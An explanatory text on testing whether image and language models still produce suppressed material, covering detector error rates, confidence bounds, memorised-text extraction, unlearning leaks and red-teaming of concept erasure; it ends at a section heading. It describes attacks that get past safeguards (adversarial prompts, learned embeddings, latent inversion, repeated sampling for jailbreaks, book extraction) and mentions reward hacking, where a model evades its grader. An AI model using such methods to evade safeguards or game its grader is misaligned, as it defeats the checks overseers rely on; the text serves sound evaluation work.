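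When the material is rare, a small error in the estimated specificity can change the corrected rate a lot. If the true specificity is 0.99 instead of 0.98, the 30 flagged pictures correspond to a rate of 2.5%. If it is 0.97, they correspond to a rate of zero, because false alarms alone would produce 30 flags. A specificity below 0.97 gives a negative rate, which can happen by chance but may also mean that the error rates were measured on the wrong kind of pictures. The correction also adds uncertainty, since the company can only estimate the error rates from a sample.

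The limit for the final test is 0.1%. At that rate, a detector with a specificity of 0.98 would produce about 20 false alarms for every picture that showed the character. People could check the flagged pictures to remove the false alarms, but they would not find the pictures the detector missed. It is simpler for people to label every picture, since one person spending five seconds on each can label 3,000 in a little over four hours. An automatic detector is more useful for tests that produce hundreds of thousands of pictures, with people checking the flagged ones and a random sample of the rest.

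### Checking the detector on the changed model

The company measured its detector's sensitivity as 0.80 on pictures from the original model. Suppression may leave the character recognisable but alter the features that the detector relies on, for instance by stretching the face or changing the costume's colours. If this lowers sensitivity to 0.40 while specificity is unchanged, the same 30 flagged pictures imply a true rate of 0.01 / 0.38, or about 2.6%. About 26 pictures would then show the character, and the detector would miss about 16 of them. If the company used the old sensitivity, it would underestimate the rate by half.

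Specificity can also change, as the results for NudeNet illustrate. Applying the formula to the 36 flags in 118 cases from *VisualErase*, with the error rates that Liu and colleagues measured on Stable Diffusion's ordinary pictures, would give a true rate of about 53%, while *VisualErase*'s own rule gave zero. The two studies differ in more than the model, including in how they count cases, but the size of the gap shows how badly error rates from another study can mislead.

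Damaged pictures can cause false alarms too. Friedrich and colleagues found that one of their models, after long further training, produced artifacts that the safety classifier misclassified as unsafe. They also tested a model trained only on pictures that the classifier considered safe. The classifier flagged 33.5% of the model's outputs a quarter of the way through training and 15.6% at the end. Malformed pictures may explain some of this difference, but the paper doesn't test this.

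The company therefore needs new labels for pictures from the changed model. Successful suppression makes this harder, because there are fewer pictures of the character to label. If 1.3% of the pictures show the character, the company would need to check about 7,700 to find 100 that do. It can save time by labelling every flagged picture, many of those just below the threshold, and a smaller random share of the rest, then weighting the results to match the whole set. It could also collect examples from a weaker version of the change, but those pictures may be less distorted, which would make the detector look better than it is. If the engineers change the weights again, the company has to repeat the check.

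### Keeping the grader separate

The detector used to build a suppression method shouldn't also be used to evaluate it. If training rewards a model for outputs that the detector doesn't flag, the model can learn either to stop drawing the material or to draw it in a way the detector misses, and both get the same score. *A Survey on Responsible Generative AI* (Gu, 2024) describes a similar problem in language models called reward hacking, where a model gets a high score by exploiting errors in the model that grades it.

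A detector can also influence the method through the training data. To make a model stop drawing Taylor Swift, *VisualErase* trained it on pictures in which software had replaced her face, and used a celebrity detector to check that she was no longer recognisable. If that detector missed one of her features, that feature could remain in the training pictures, and the same detector would probably miss it again in the model's outputs.

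For example, suppose the company used its detector, with its original sensitivity of 0.80, as the output filter. Of the 13 pictures in 1,000 that show the character, the filter would block about 10 and let 3 through. If the company then graded the remaining pictures with the same detector and threshold, it would measure a rate of zero, because the filter would already have blocked every picture the detector flags. The actual rate would be about 0.3%, three times the company's limit.

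A second detector helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Q16 and Stable Diffusion's safety checker both use CLIP, and some versions of Stable Diffusion use it to process prompts, so they may share blind spots. Friedrich and colleagues used LlavaGuard both to filter training data and to grade the resulting models, so it matters to their conclusion that three other classifiers agreed. The company does not use its output filter for grading, and its labellers had no part in building the filter.

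## Estimating how often the material still appears

The tester can count the hits in a labelled sample, but the claim covers everything the product will generate. Suppose the company wrote 200 prompts, generated one picture from each and found no sign of the character. A product that generated the character 1% of the time, ten times the company's limit, would have a 13% chance of this result. If it generated ten million pictures, about 100,000 would show the character.

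### What a clean sample permits

If each picture independently has a chance r of showing the character, the chance of no hits in n pictures is (1 − r)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, so n · ln(1 − r) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small r, ln(1 − r) is close to −r, which gives r ≈ 3/n. At any higher rate, a sample with no hits would turn up less than 5% of the time.

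Zero hits in 1,000 pictures puts an upper bound of 0.3% on how often the character appears. Over ten million requests, the model could produce anywhere from zero to about 30,000 pictures of the character, and the test can't show where in that range the true number lies.

When there are some hits, the bound is the rate at which there would be a 5% chance of getting that many or fewer. This is the Clopper-Pearson bound, and *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* (Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn, 2024) proposes it for measuring leaks from language models. For low rates, it works out as follows.

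| Hits | 95% upper bound | Pictures needed to support a 0.1% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | about 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | about 4,700 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | about 6,300 |
| 4 | 9.2/n | about 9,200 |

These are one-sided bounds. A two-sided 95% interval leaves 2.5% at each end, which raises the first bound to 3.7/n. The company only needs to rule out rates that are too high, so it uses one-sided bounds and records that choice before the test.

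A small test is also more likely to fail a good product. With 3,000 pictures, the company can't allow any hits, so a product with a true rate of 0.02%, a fifth of the limit, would fail 45% of the time. With 10,000 pictures, it can allow four hits, and the same product would fail only about 5% of the time. The company therefore decides in advance to test 10,000 pictures.

### Repeated pictures from one prompt

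The easiest way to get 10,000 pictures is to write a few prompts and run each one many times, but pictures from the same prompt tend to either all contain the unwanted material or all lack it. If a certain wording gets past the safeguards, it will probably do so again, and if it doesn't, running it 20 more times reveals little about other wordings.

The within-prompt correlation ρ measures this tendency. For a rare hit, ρ is roughly the chance that a second picture shows the character given that another picture from the same prompt does. Let v be the variance of one picture's result (1 for a hit, 0 otherwise). The number of hits among m pictures from one prompt then has variance

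mv + m(m − 1)ρv = mv · [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The second term on the left comes from the pairs of pictures and would be zero if the pictures were independent. The factor in square brackets is the design effect, and dividing the number of pictures by it gives the effective sample size.

With 50 prompts, 20 pictures each and a within-prompt correlation of ρ = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7, so the 1,000 pictures carry about as much information as 149 independent ones. If none shows the character, the upper bound is about 2%, compared with 0.3% for 1,000 independent pictures. At a rate of 2%, ten million requests could produce 200,000 pictures of the character.

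The 2% is approximate because the exact bound depends on how the hits are spread over prompts. Suppose a few bad prompts produce the character in 30% of their pictures and all other prompts never do. Twenty pictures will almost certainly expose a bad prompt, so if the test finds no hits, all 50 tested prompts are almost certainly good. Up to 5.8% of all prompts could still be bad, which gives an overall rate of up to 1.7%.

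Generating more pictures from the same prompts soon stops helping. At ρ = 0.3, the effective sample size for 50 prompts cannot exceed 50/0.3, or about 167, however many pictures the tester generates. The same problem affects large published tests. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses 9,000 generations per language model, but they come from only 90 prompts. It averages the prompts' failure rates and multiplies the result by the expected number of requests to predict incidents. If the within-prompt correlation were also 0.3, the 9,000 generations would be equivalent to about 290 independent ones.

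A tester who finds no hits can't estimate ρ from the results. The original model's results give some idea of it, but suppression may block most wordings completely and leave a few that nearly always produce the material, which would raise ρ. Generating only one picture per prompt avoids the problem, provided the prompts aren't near-copies of each other. If the company wrote 200 templates and filled in each 50 times, a correlation of 0.02 within templates would halve the effective sample size.

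The company instead selects 10,000 suitable prompts at random from its logs, each from a different user, and generates one picture from each prompt. Suppose the labellers find the character in two of the pictures. The estimated rate is 0.02% and the upper bound is 0.063%, so the product passes the test for ordinary use. Ten million such requests would produce about 2,000 pictures of the character, or 6,300 at the upper bound. Any that the labellers missed would raise both figures.

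### The probability of a passage

A tester who can see a language model's output probabilities can avoid most of this sampling when checking for a known passage of text. The usual extraction test takes 100 tokens of training data, prompts the model with the first 50 and checks whether it reproduces the other 50 exactly. Most researchers use greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. The same prompt therefore always gives the same output, and each passage either passes or fails.

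*Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) replaces this yes-or-no result with a probability. The chance q that the model produces the passage in one sample is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. Running the model once over the known passage gives all of these probabilities. If each of the 50 tokens has a probability of 90%, q is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

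As with repeated pictures, the passage appears at least once in n independent samples with probability 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. To reach a chosen probability p, a user needs

n ≥ ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − q).

At q = 0.001, the formula gives 693 samples for a 50% chance of at least one hit and 2,995 for a 95% chance. The company would also need 2,995 pictures with no hits to support its 0.1% limit, because both calculations find the number of draws that makes at least one hit 95% likely. Hayes and colleagues checked the formula by generating 1,000 continuations for each of 250 Wikipedia passages, and the observed frequencies matched its predictions.

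Greedy decoding can miss passages that are quite easy to extract. In one example from Pythia 12B, an open-weight model, the first 36 tokens of the continuation matched the training data. The correct 37th token was only the second most probable, so greedy decoding chose another and the output diverged from the training data. Every later token in the true passage would have ranked first. With ordinary random sampling, the model produced the whole passage 16.2% of the time. The true passage was also more probable overall than the greedy output, because choosing the most probable token at each step doesn't always produce the most probable sequence.

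To see how common this is, Hayes and colleagues tested 10,000 examples from the Enron emails, a public collection of company correspondence in Pythia's training data. Greedy decoding extracted 1.3% of them from Pythia 2.8B, while the probabilistic method gave a maximum of 9.04%. For Pythia 12B, the figures were 3.07% and 16.07%. Greedy decoding can also rank models wrongly. It extracted more from Pythia 1B than from GPT-Neo 1.3B, but GPT-Neo leaked more under repeated sampling at every number of attempts.

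For users who make only a few attempts, greedy decoding can instead overstate the risk. If a passage counts as extracted when the user has at least a 50% chance of getting it, a user of Pythia 2.8B needs more than 17 samples per example before the extraction rate reaches the 1.3% found with greedy decoding.

With enough attempts, a model might also produce a passage by chance. Hayes and colleagues therefore ran the same test on 10,000 emails that weren't in the training data. They counted a text as extractable if the model had at least a 90% chance of producing it within 500,000 attempts. By that measure, 0.3% of these emails were extractable, compared with 4.4% of the training examples. Chance can't explain most of the extraction, but a tester who allows very many attempts needs a control like this one.

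*Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies the formula to language models that fill in tokens in an order other than left to right. The method is harder to extend to near-copies, because the tester would have to add up the probabilities of an enormous number of slightly altered versions of a passage. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) develops an approximation based on beam search, which follows several promising continuations at once.

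### Whole books

An average over many passages can hide a work that a model has memorised completely. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a torrented collection of nearly 200,000 books. They chose half at random and half deliberately, including popular titles and books by authors suing Meta. They used a sliding window like the CleanSlate benchmark's and the same 0.1% threshold for counting a passage as extracted, but their prompts and continuations were 50 tokens each.

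A developer who promises to suppress a particular book has to test that book, because extraction varies widely between books. Llama 3.1 70B's extraction rate was about 0.6% for random passages from Books3, but the extractable passages in the first Harry Potter book covered about 96.3% of its text. When the threshold was raised to 50%, so that passages counted only if they could be extracted in an average of two attempts or fewer, they still covered 43.3% of that book, compared with 0.12% of *Sandman Slim*. Most of the 200 books had less than 2% coverage even at the 0.1% threshold.

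The extraction rate also depends on prompt length. About 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* was extractable from the same model with 50-token prompts, and nearly 80% with 800-token prompts. A low rate from short prompts would have been weak evidence about what a user could extract by pasting in several pages.

As a control, Cooper and colleagues ran the test on Phi 4, whose training data contained no complete copyrighted books. In the book they report in detail, the only extractable passages were widely copied quotations, such as verses from the King James Bible. The controls support their 0.1% threshold and suggest that it misses some memorised text. Cooper and colleagues also used beam search to generate the Harry Potter copy mentioned earlier, which scored 0.992 out of 1 for similarity to the original.

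Commercial services usually give testers less control and add safeguards. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested the four commercial models discussed earlier and recovered anywhere from part of a chapter to nearly a whole book. Most experiments recovered 10% of a book or less. They used different settings for each service and reported the most successful ones, so their results show what was possible at the time but can't be used to estimate a rate for ordinary users or rank the services fairly.

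### Unlearned models under repeated sampling

Unlearning can change a model's greedy answer while leaving the old one fairly probable. Scholten and colleagues tested a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter, and greedy decoding suggested that it had. When they sampled repeatedly, the upper bound on the chance of a correct answer exceeded 10% for 38% of the questions. An upper bound also depends on the sample size, so the true chance for those questions may be below 10%. With 20 samples and no correct answers, the 95% bound would be about 14%.

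In *Leak@k*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) measured how the chance of a leak grows as more answers are drawn. They used TOFU, a set of questions about invented authors, and drew 200 answers to each question from several versions of a small Llama model. An automatic judge counted an answer as a leak if it implied the correct one. The researchers then calculated the chance that k answers picked at random from the 200 would include at least one leak. For example, if 2 of the 200 are leaks, a random selection of 64 has a 54% chance of including at least one.

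The table shows the average over all questions, with the model's full range of possible tokens available at each step.

| Model | 1 answer | 8 answers | 128 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 28.8% | 63.5% | 88.6% |
| Never taught | 16.9% | 38.0% | 62.2% |
| NPO | 20.6% | 47.6% | 74.5% |
| BLUR-NPO | 10.9% | 30.7% | 55.2% |
| RULE-GradDiff | 0.1% | 0.6% | 4.1% |

The never-taught model had never seen the answers, so its 62.2% must come from lucky guesses or mistakes by the judge. NPO, a common unlearning method, scores about 12 points higher after 128 answers, which suggests that some knowledge remains. BLUR-NPO scores 55.2%, which is below the never-taught model and so is not evidence of remaining knowledge. Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that almost all existing methods fail to make models forget, which looks too strong given these results.

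RULE-GradDiff, which uses the researchers' own method, repeatedly samples answers during unlearning and adds the leaking ones to the forget set. It does best if the aim is to keep users from getting correct answers. But it leaks so much less than the never-taught model that it would fail a test of whether it behaves as if it had never been taught the material. Its training also selects leaks with the same kind of automatic score used to grade it, which may make its results look better than they are.

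These results also show why a tester can't put an average rate into 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. If the never-taught model had a 16.9% chance of leaking on every question, eight answers to a question would include at least one leak 77% of the time. The actual figure is 38.0%, because the model often gets some questions right and almost never gets others right. The tester has to apply the formula to each question separately and then average the results.

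Sampling settings also make a large difference. When the model could choose only from the few most probable tokens, leakage on TOFU stayed nearly constant as the number of answers grew. A tester should use the product's own settings and, if customers can change them, also test the settings that leak most.

### Forecasting from small tests

A test can also use differences between prompts to predict failures too rare for it to observe. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability that each test prompt produces the unwanted output, even if the output never appears. They then study how the highest of these probabilities grows as the number of prompts increases.

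Suppose the most dangerous 1 in 100 prompts each have at least a 10⁻⁶ probability of producing the material, and the most dangerous 1 in 1,000 each have at least a 10⁻⁴ probability. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4. If it shrinks by another third each time the prompts become ten times rarer, the probability will reach about 0.2% for the most dangerous 1 in 10,000 and about 1.7% for the most dangerous 1 in 100,000. Jones and colleagues fit this relationship to the ten highest probabilities in the test. It follows from extreme value theory, the mathematics of the largest values in a sample, if the probabilities have a suitable distribution.

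Tests of the method mainly used requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, with several Claude models. Forecasts of the highest probability among 90,000 prompts, based on 900 prompts, were within a factor of ten 86% of the time. Over all the settings in the main experiment, the figure was 72%, and the average error was a factor of about 50. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts. They are accurate enough to warn a developer that failures are likely, but not to decide whether a product meets a 0.1% limit.

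Measuring very small probabilities can take many samples. If a prompt produces harmful text once in 10,000 attempts, 500 ordinary samples have a 5% chance of including any. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports using importance sampling to estimate probabilities of this size from 500 samples. The tester alters the model so that it produces harmful text more often, samples from the altered model, and weights each output by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. A harmful output that is 1,000 times as likely under the altered model therefore counts as a thousandth of a harmful output. The tester needs access to the model's weights, and the estimate will be too low if the original model fails in ways that the altered model rarely does.

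Finding varied examples of rare failures is also difficult. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compares methods for sampling them efficiently. None of the earlier training methods it tested beat a simple baseline, which collects real failures by ordinary sampling and trains the model further on them. For very rare failures, collecting those first examples may take the most compute.

Forecasts fail when the test prompts contain no sign of the problem. If one wording in a million switches the safeguards off, 1,000 other prompts won't reveal it, and the fitted line will be wrong even if it matches the test data closely. With only ten data points, the fit also depends heavily on chance. Jones and colleagues extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude, so a forecast from 1,000 prompts to a billion, which spans six, would go far beyond what they checked.

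Forecasts can also be wrong when deployment prompts differ in kind from test prompts. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) tested forecasts on a small language model when the two sets of prompts came from different families. The change increased the forecast error in nine of ten runs. Further training designed to make failures easier to forecast reduced the error, but that training included examples of the same change, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen with a change nobody expected.

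A developer can reduce this problem by testing a new model on requests from real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) found a correlation of 0.91, on a logarithmic scale, between predicted and actual rates of misbehaviour. This makes the predictions look more accurate than they are, because rates that span several orders of magnitude can correlate strongly even if many predictions are off by a factor of two or three. The method predicted the new rate better than the previous model's rate did for 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, but for only 3 of the 9 whose rate changed less. The largest errors came mainly from differences between the test environment and the real product, rather than from changes in what users asked.

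Past requests also can't represent people who change their prompts in response to the new safeguards. Jones and colleagues leave these users out of their forecasts, and the company's upper bound of 0.063% doesn't apply to them either.

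## Searching for inputs that bring the material back

To test the determined-user claim, the company has to search for prompts that get past its safeguards. Researchers call this adversarial probing or red-teaming. The result depends on the product and on how hard the testers search, so they have to report both.

### Access, budget and adaptation

The access testers need depends on the claim they are testing. The company's testers may only type text, while a developer who releases a model's weights has to allow searches that use those weights. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) similarly sorts attacks on image models with erased concepts by the type of input they vary and the access they need.

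| What the search varies | Access needed | What a success shows |
|---|---|---|
| Wording chosen by people | Prompts only | A user with similar skill and patience can get the material |
| Wording chosen by a program | Prompts only, or the weights for some programs | Some text input produces the material, though perhaps not one a person would think of |
| A learned embedding (a list of numbers that stands in for a word) | Usually the weights | The model can draw the material if the input specifies it well enough |
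| The starting noise | Usually the weights | The model can turn some starting noise into the material |
| The weights themselves, through further training | The weights | The material returns after a certain amount of training |

The budget has to cover queries, computing and people's time. Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2023), in *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models*, report most of this information for their embedding search. They assume an attacker who has the weights but can't change them, knows the erasure method and can find example pictures online. Most of their searches used 6 to 30 pictures and 1,000 optimisation steps on one graphics processor.

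The tester should report success at several points within the budget. Suppose the company runs a trial search with two groups of five testers, one for the original product and one for the changed product.

| Pictures requested by each tester | Successful testers, original product | Successful testers, changed product |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 100 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 1,000 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
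| 2,000 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

The changed product fails, but getting it to produce the character now takes far more work. The results for the original product also show that the testers were competent.

Part of any search's success comes from repetition alone. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, took 160 supposedly harmful requests from a study of jailbreaks and sent each one unchanged to a small Llama 2 chat model 50 times, with the randomness turned up. The model complied at least once with 83% of the requests. The best jailbreak in the original study, also with about 50 attempts, had reached 88%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but a new attack should have to beat plain repetition before evaluators attribute its success to its design.

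The search also has to adapt to the method under test, because a developer can train a model to resist a published list of attack prompts without making it resist new ones. For language models, *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) borrows an approach from *REBEL* (2026) in which a second model writes prompts and refines them over several rounds. It runs this search only on the four unlearning methods that did best on ordinary questions, since there is no need for a cleverer attack on a method that already fails those. The company tells its testers about both the weight change and the filter, and lets them see which requests the filter blocks.

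As with the test pictures, prompts used to repair the product can't also serve as the final test. The company therefore brings in five new testers for the final search and doesn't show them the prompts from the trial search.

People must also confirm every apparent success. If a program generates 392 pictures and keeps the one its detector scores highest, it will tend to select the detector's mistakes. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm among 392 pictures without the character is 99.96% with a specificity of 0.98, and still 54% with a specificity of 0.998.

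### M-ErasureBench

Weng and colleagues built M-ErasureBench to compare several kinds of input on the same erased models. They erased ten everyday classes, such as airplanes, cats and trucks, from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with each of three methods: ESD, Unified Concept Editing (UCE) and Receler. Receler trains the model on adversarial prompts so that it learns to resist them.

The plain-text test used five short prompts per class, such as "A photo of" followed by the class name, with 30 random starting points for each prompt. This gave 150 pictures per class. The adversarial-text test used the same prompts after altering them with Ring-A-Bell, an existing attack program.

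The other two tests started from the original model's pictures of each class. In one, a program learned an embedding from each picture. In the other, it used latent inversion, running the denoising process backwards to find starting noise that would reproduce the picture. The program made these calculations on either the erased model or the original model as a stand-in. The table shows how often the detector found the erased class in the new pictures.

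| Input | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 26.5% | 18.5% | 15.0% |
| Adversarial text | 66.7% | 36.9% | 14.8% |
| Embedding learned on the erased model | 91.1% | 90.4% | 56.0% |
| Embedding learned on the original model | 41.2% | 35.7% | 12.4% |
| The same, from slightly altered pictures | 74.0% | 54.2% | 15.1% |
| Noise from the erased model, empty prompt | 92.9% | 94.9% | 94.4% |
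| Noise from the original model, empty prompt | 57.3% | 95.2% | 79.0% |

The unmodified model produced images of the class in 96.1% of cases with plain text and 95.0% with adversarial text. ESD therefore prevented most of these images with plain text, but only about a third with adversarial text.

Only the first two rows apply to a text-only service like the company's. Weng and colleagues apply the term "black-box" to the tests that use the original model, but the attacker still has to feed an embedding or chosen noise into the erased model, which a text box doesn't allow.

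Receler's average rate barely changed under adversarial text, which Weng and colleagues attribute to its training. But its rate for automobiles rose from 50.7% to 78.9%, while the rates for cats, deer and horses fell to zero. The adversarial text came from one existing attack with its standard settings, so 14.8% measures how Receler handles that attack, not a search designed to defeat it.

The same problem affects IRECE, the defence that Weng and colleagues propose. Partway through generation, IRECE finds the regions of the picture linked to the erased class and replaces them with random noise. In the test with noise from the erased model and an empty prompt, this reduced the rates to 35.1% for ESD, 54.5% for UCE and 42.2% for Receler. However, the attack inputs were the same as before, and an attacker who knew about IRECE might do better.

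The benchmark covers fairly old technology. Stable Diffusion 1.4 dates from 2022, and all three erasure methods first appeared in 2023. Results for newer methods are mixed. According to *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026), some methods that train the model resist adversarial prompts well but make its other pictures noticeably worse, while methods that edit the weights directly take less compute but often fail. *Prototype-Guided Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports good results against most attacks for a method not designed to resist them, and also tests it on other diffusion architectures. Both papers promote their own methods, and the first relies on two published attack benchmarks. Shi and colleagues still list robustness to adaptive attacks as an open problem.

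### When the input supplies the material

The highest rates in M-ErasureBench are the hardest to interpret. Weng and colleagues acknowledge that the noise a program calculates from a picture of an airplane contains a lot of information about that airplane. With an empty prompt, the bracketed term in the guidance rule is zero, so a method that changes how the model responds to words has little effect. The program mostly reverses its earlier calculation and recovers the original picture. A model trained without pictures of airplanes might be able to do this too.

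Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues provide some evidence for this concern in *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (2024). They cut a picture of a church into small squares, shuffled them, and ran latent inversion on a model that had been modified to erase churches. The model reproduced the scrambled picture. When the researchers put the squares back in order, the result was blurry, but its CLIP similarity to the word "church" was only 10% lower than the original picture's. The model had presumably never learned that arrangement of squares, so most of the information must have come from the input.

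To limit this problem, they check whether the noise is typical of the random noise that the model normally starts from. Less likely noise gets a higher score, and about 95% of random draws score between 23,070 and 23,430. The noise for the intact church scored about 23,050, just below this range, and the noise for the scrambled church scored about 23,890, far above it. This check can catch very unnatural inputs, but typical noise can still encode a specific picture. A user is very unlikely to find such noise by chance, because all 16,384 of its numbers have to be nearly right.

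Text can supply material too. Someone who describes a character's ears, face, costume and proportions in enough detail may get a good likeness from a model that has never seen the character. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) make a similar objection to attacks on language models. Earlier researchers had used a program to find a 100-token string that raised an unlearned model's accuracy to nearly 55% when placed before questions about hazardous biology. With a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, such a string can carry 100 × log₂ 32,000, or about 1,500 bits. Specifying the answers to 55% of about 1,300 four-option questions takes 1,300 × 2 × 0.55, or 1,430 bits. In principle, the string could therefore contain all the answers the model got right.

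That calculation gives only the string's maximum capacity. The program had used fewer than ten questions to find the string, so it had no obvious way to encode the answers to the others. Feng and colleagues therefore trained a copy of a small Llama model until it had memorised the test questions, used that copy and seven questions to find a string, and gave the string to the original model. The original model's accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. They conclude that the string can inject knowledge, but it may instead have helped the model use biology it already knew, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. They recommend that researchers measure how much information an attack could add, set a limit on it and publish that limit, which is sensible under either explanation.

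The best control is to run the same search on a never-taught model and count only the excess:

excess = success rate on the tested model − success rate on the never-taught model.

If latent inversion brings back airplanes in 93% of cases on an erased model and 90% on a never-taught model, the excess is only 3 percentage points. If the never-taught model's rate is 20%, the excess is 73 points, which is strong evidence that the erased model kept some knowledge of airplanes. The tester has to repeat the search on the never-taught model with the same budget. Reusing the inputs found on the erased model would be unfair, because the search tuned them to that model. M-ErasureBench has no such control, so its results for embeddings and noise don't show how much knowledge the erased models kept.

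Pham and colleagues ran a version of this control for embeddings. They trained two small diffusion models on handwritten digits, one with all ten digits and one without zeros, and searched each for an embedding that would produce a zero. The search worked worse on the model that had never seen zeros. They also searched Stable Diffusion 1.4 for four film characters. The search worked well for Sonic and Miles Morales, who appear many times in the LAION-5B collection, and much worse for Gwen Stacy, who appears rarely, and Spiderman 2099, whom they couldn't find there. These results support their view that an embedding mostly retrieves what a model has learned. But they show example pictures instead of success rates, so readers can't calculate the difference in success rates. The results also don't extend to searches over starting noise, which holds far more information than an embedding.

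The same subtraction works for attacks that retrain the model. *UNO* (2025) compares how readily retraining brings out the material in unlearned models and in a model that never learned it. The unlearned models produced less of the material than the model that never learned it on handwritten digits, but more on celebrity faces.

The company can't afford to train a model on data that excludes the studio's character. It could instead commission an artist to draw 40 pictures of a new character of similar complexity and keep them unpublished. Other testers would then try to make the product draw the new character, with the same budget as the testers who searched for the studio's character. If both groups succeeded about equally often, detailed descriptions could explain most of the successes.

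This wouldn't change the verdict on the determined-user claim, because the studio objects to pictures of its character wherever the information came from. But it would help the engineers decide what to work on. If descriptions are the main cause, further changes to what the model knows about the character probably won't help much, and the company should improve the output filter instead. Only the excess counts when judging a claim that a method removed something from the model.

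### Comparing success rates

Two of the papers above attacked the same erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with learned embeddings, and got very different results.

| Method and input | Pham and colleagues | Weng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| ESD, plain text | 0.2% | 26.5% |
| ESD, learned embedding | 60.1% | 91.1% |
| UCE, plain text | 2.9% | 18.5% |
| UCE, learned embedding | 59.4% | 90.4% |

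The two studies used different objects, detectors and searches, so their figures don't show that one group's attack was stronger or that its erased models were worse. Pham and colleagues counted a picture only if the classifier ResNet-50 ranked the object first among all its labels, whereas the other study only required GroundingDINO to find the named object. Even the unmodified model scored 77.9% in one study and 96.1% in the other. One search learned a single embedding from 30 pictures of an object, and the other learned a separate embedding from each picture.

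Comparing two jailbreaks can be meaningless if one generates more answers per request than the other. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a paper that claimed its jailbreak was better than an older one because it succeeded on 89% of requests instead of 31%. The new method generated 392 answers to each request and kept the most promising, while the older one generated a single final answer. If each answer had a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 would succeed 98% of the time.

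The requests also have to be ones that a safe system should refuse, because a high success rate on other requests is hardly evidence of danger. Chouldechova and colleagues read the 160 requests in the jailbreak study and found some that broke no reasonable rule, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten requests about political activities.

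Even with the same requests and budget, the judge may make different mistakes on different systems. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems each produce harmful answers half the time and the judge correctly classifies 80% of the answers from each, yet the measured success rates are 60% and 46%. These rates could arise if the judge's sensitivity and specificity were 0.90 and 0.70 on the first system, and 0.76 and 0.84 on the second. Testers therefore need to check the judge separately on each system and each kind of attack.

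Even a fair comparison may apply only to the material tested. *REBEL* attacked models that had unlearned hazardous biology, and its search succeeded 60% of the time against NPO and 33% against SimNPO. On TOFU's questions about invented authors, it succeeded 36.25% of the time against NPO and 60% against SimNPO. Standard tests without an attack had given the two methods broadly similar scores on TOFU, so they did not show this difference.

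The answer format also affects measured accuracy. With the optimised string described earlier, Feng and colleagues measured 53.9% accuracy when the model chose a letter and 26.3% when it wrote out its answer. The lower figure is close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. A tester who cares about what users can learn in conversation should give more weight to the written answers.

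### When the search finds nothing

One confirmed picture of the character disproves the claim that a determined user can't get it within the budget, but a failed search doesn't prove the claim. Suppose all five new testers fail in the final search. The product meets the company's standard, but the result is still compatible with nearly half of similar testers succeeding. If p is the share who would succeed, the chance that all five fail is (1 − p)⁵, which only falls to 5% when p reaches 45%. To bring this upper bound on p below 5%, the company would need 59 testers, and all of them would have to fail. Having each of the five request more pictures wouldn't fix this, because they might all overlook the same approach.

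A search can also fail for reasons other than successful suppression. Pham and colleagues couldn't recover churches or English springer spaniels from models treated with a method called Forget-Me-Not. The detection rate was 0.0% both before and after their search. They note that some models that resisted their search also drew poor pictures for unrelated prompts. A tester should therefore check that the model can still draw things similar to the suppressed material before counting a failed search as a success for the method.

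The choice of attack also affects the result. *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) reports that neither prompt attacks nor further training restored much of its models' knowledge about cyberattacks. Their accuracy stayed at or below 0.25, about what guessing among four options would give. This is encouraging, but it covers only the attacks that the method's developers tried. In M-ErasureBench, Receler also looked secure against adversarial text, but learned embeddings raised its rate to 56.0%. Part of that increase may have come from the input.

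For a public service, the tested budget may also be too small, because thousands of people can search at once and share what they find. Even if one person needs a month to discover a working prompt, others can then copy it in a few seconds. Once that happens, the five testers' failure is only weak evidence of how hard it is for a user to get the character.

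## Testing whether an image model has lost a concept or avoids it

A failed search may mean that the model can no longer draw the material or that the testers tried the wrong inputs. The company in the running example can accept this uncertainty because its users can only type prompts, but a developer who releases a model's weights can't.

### Two ways for a concept to disappear

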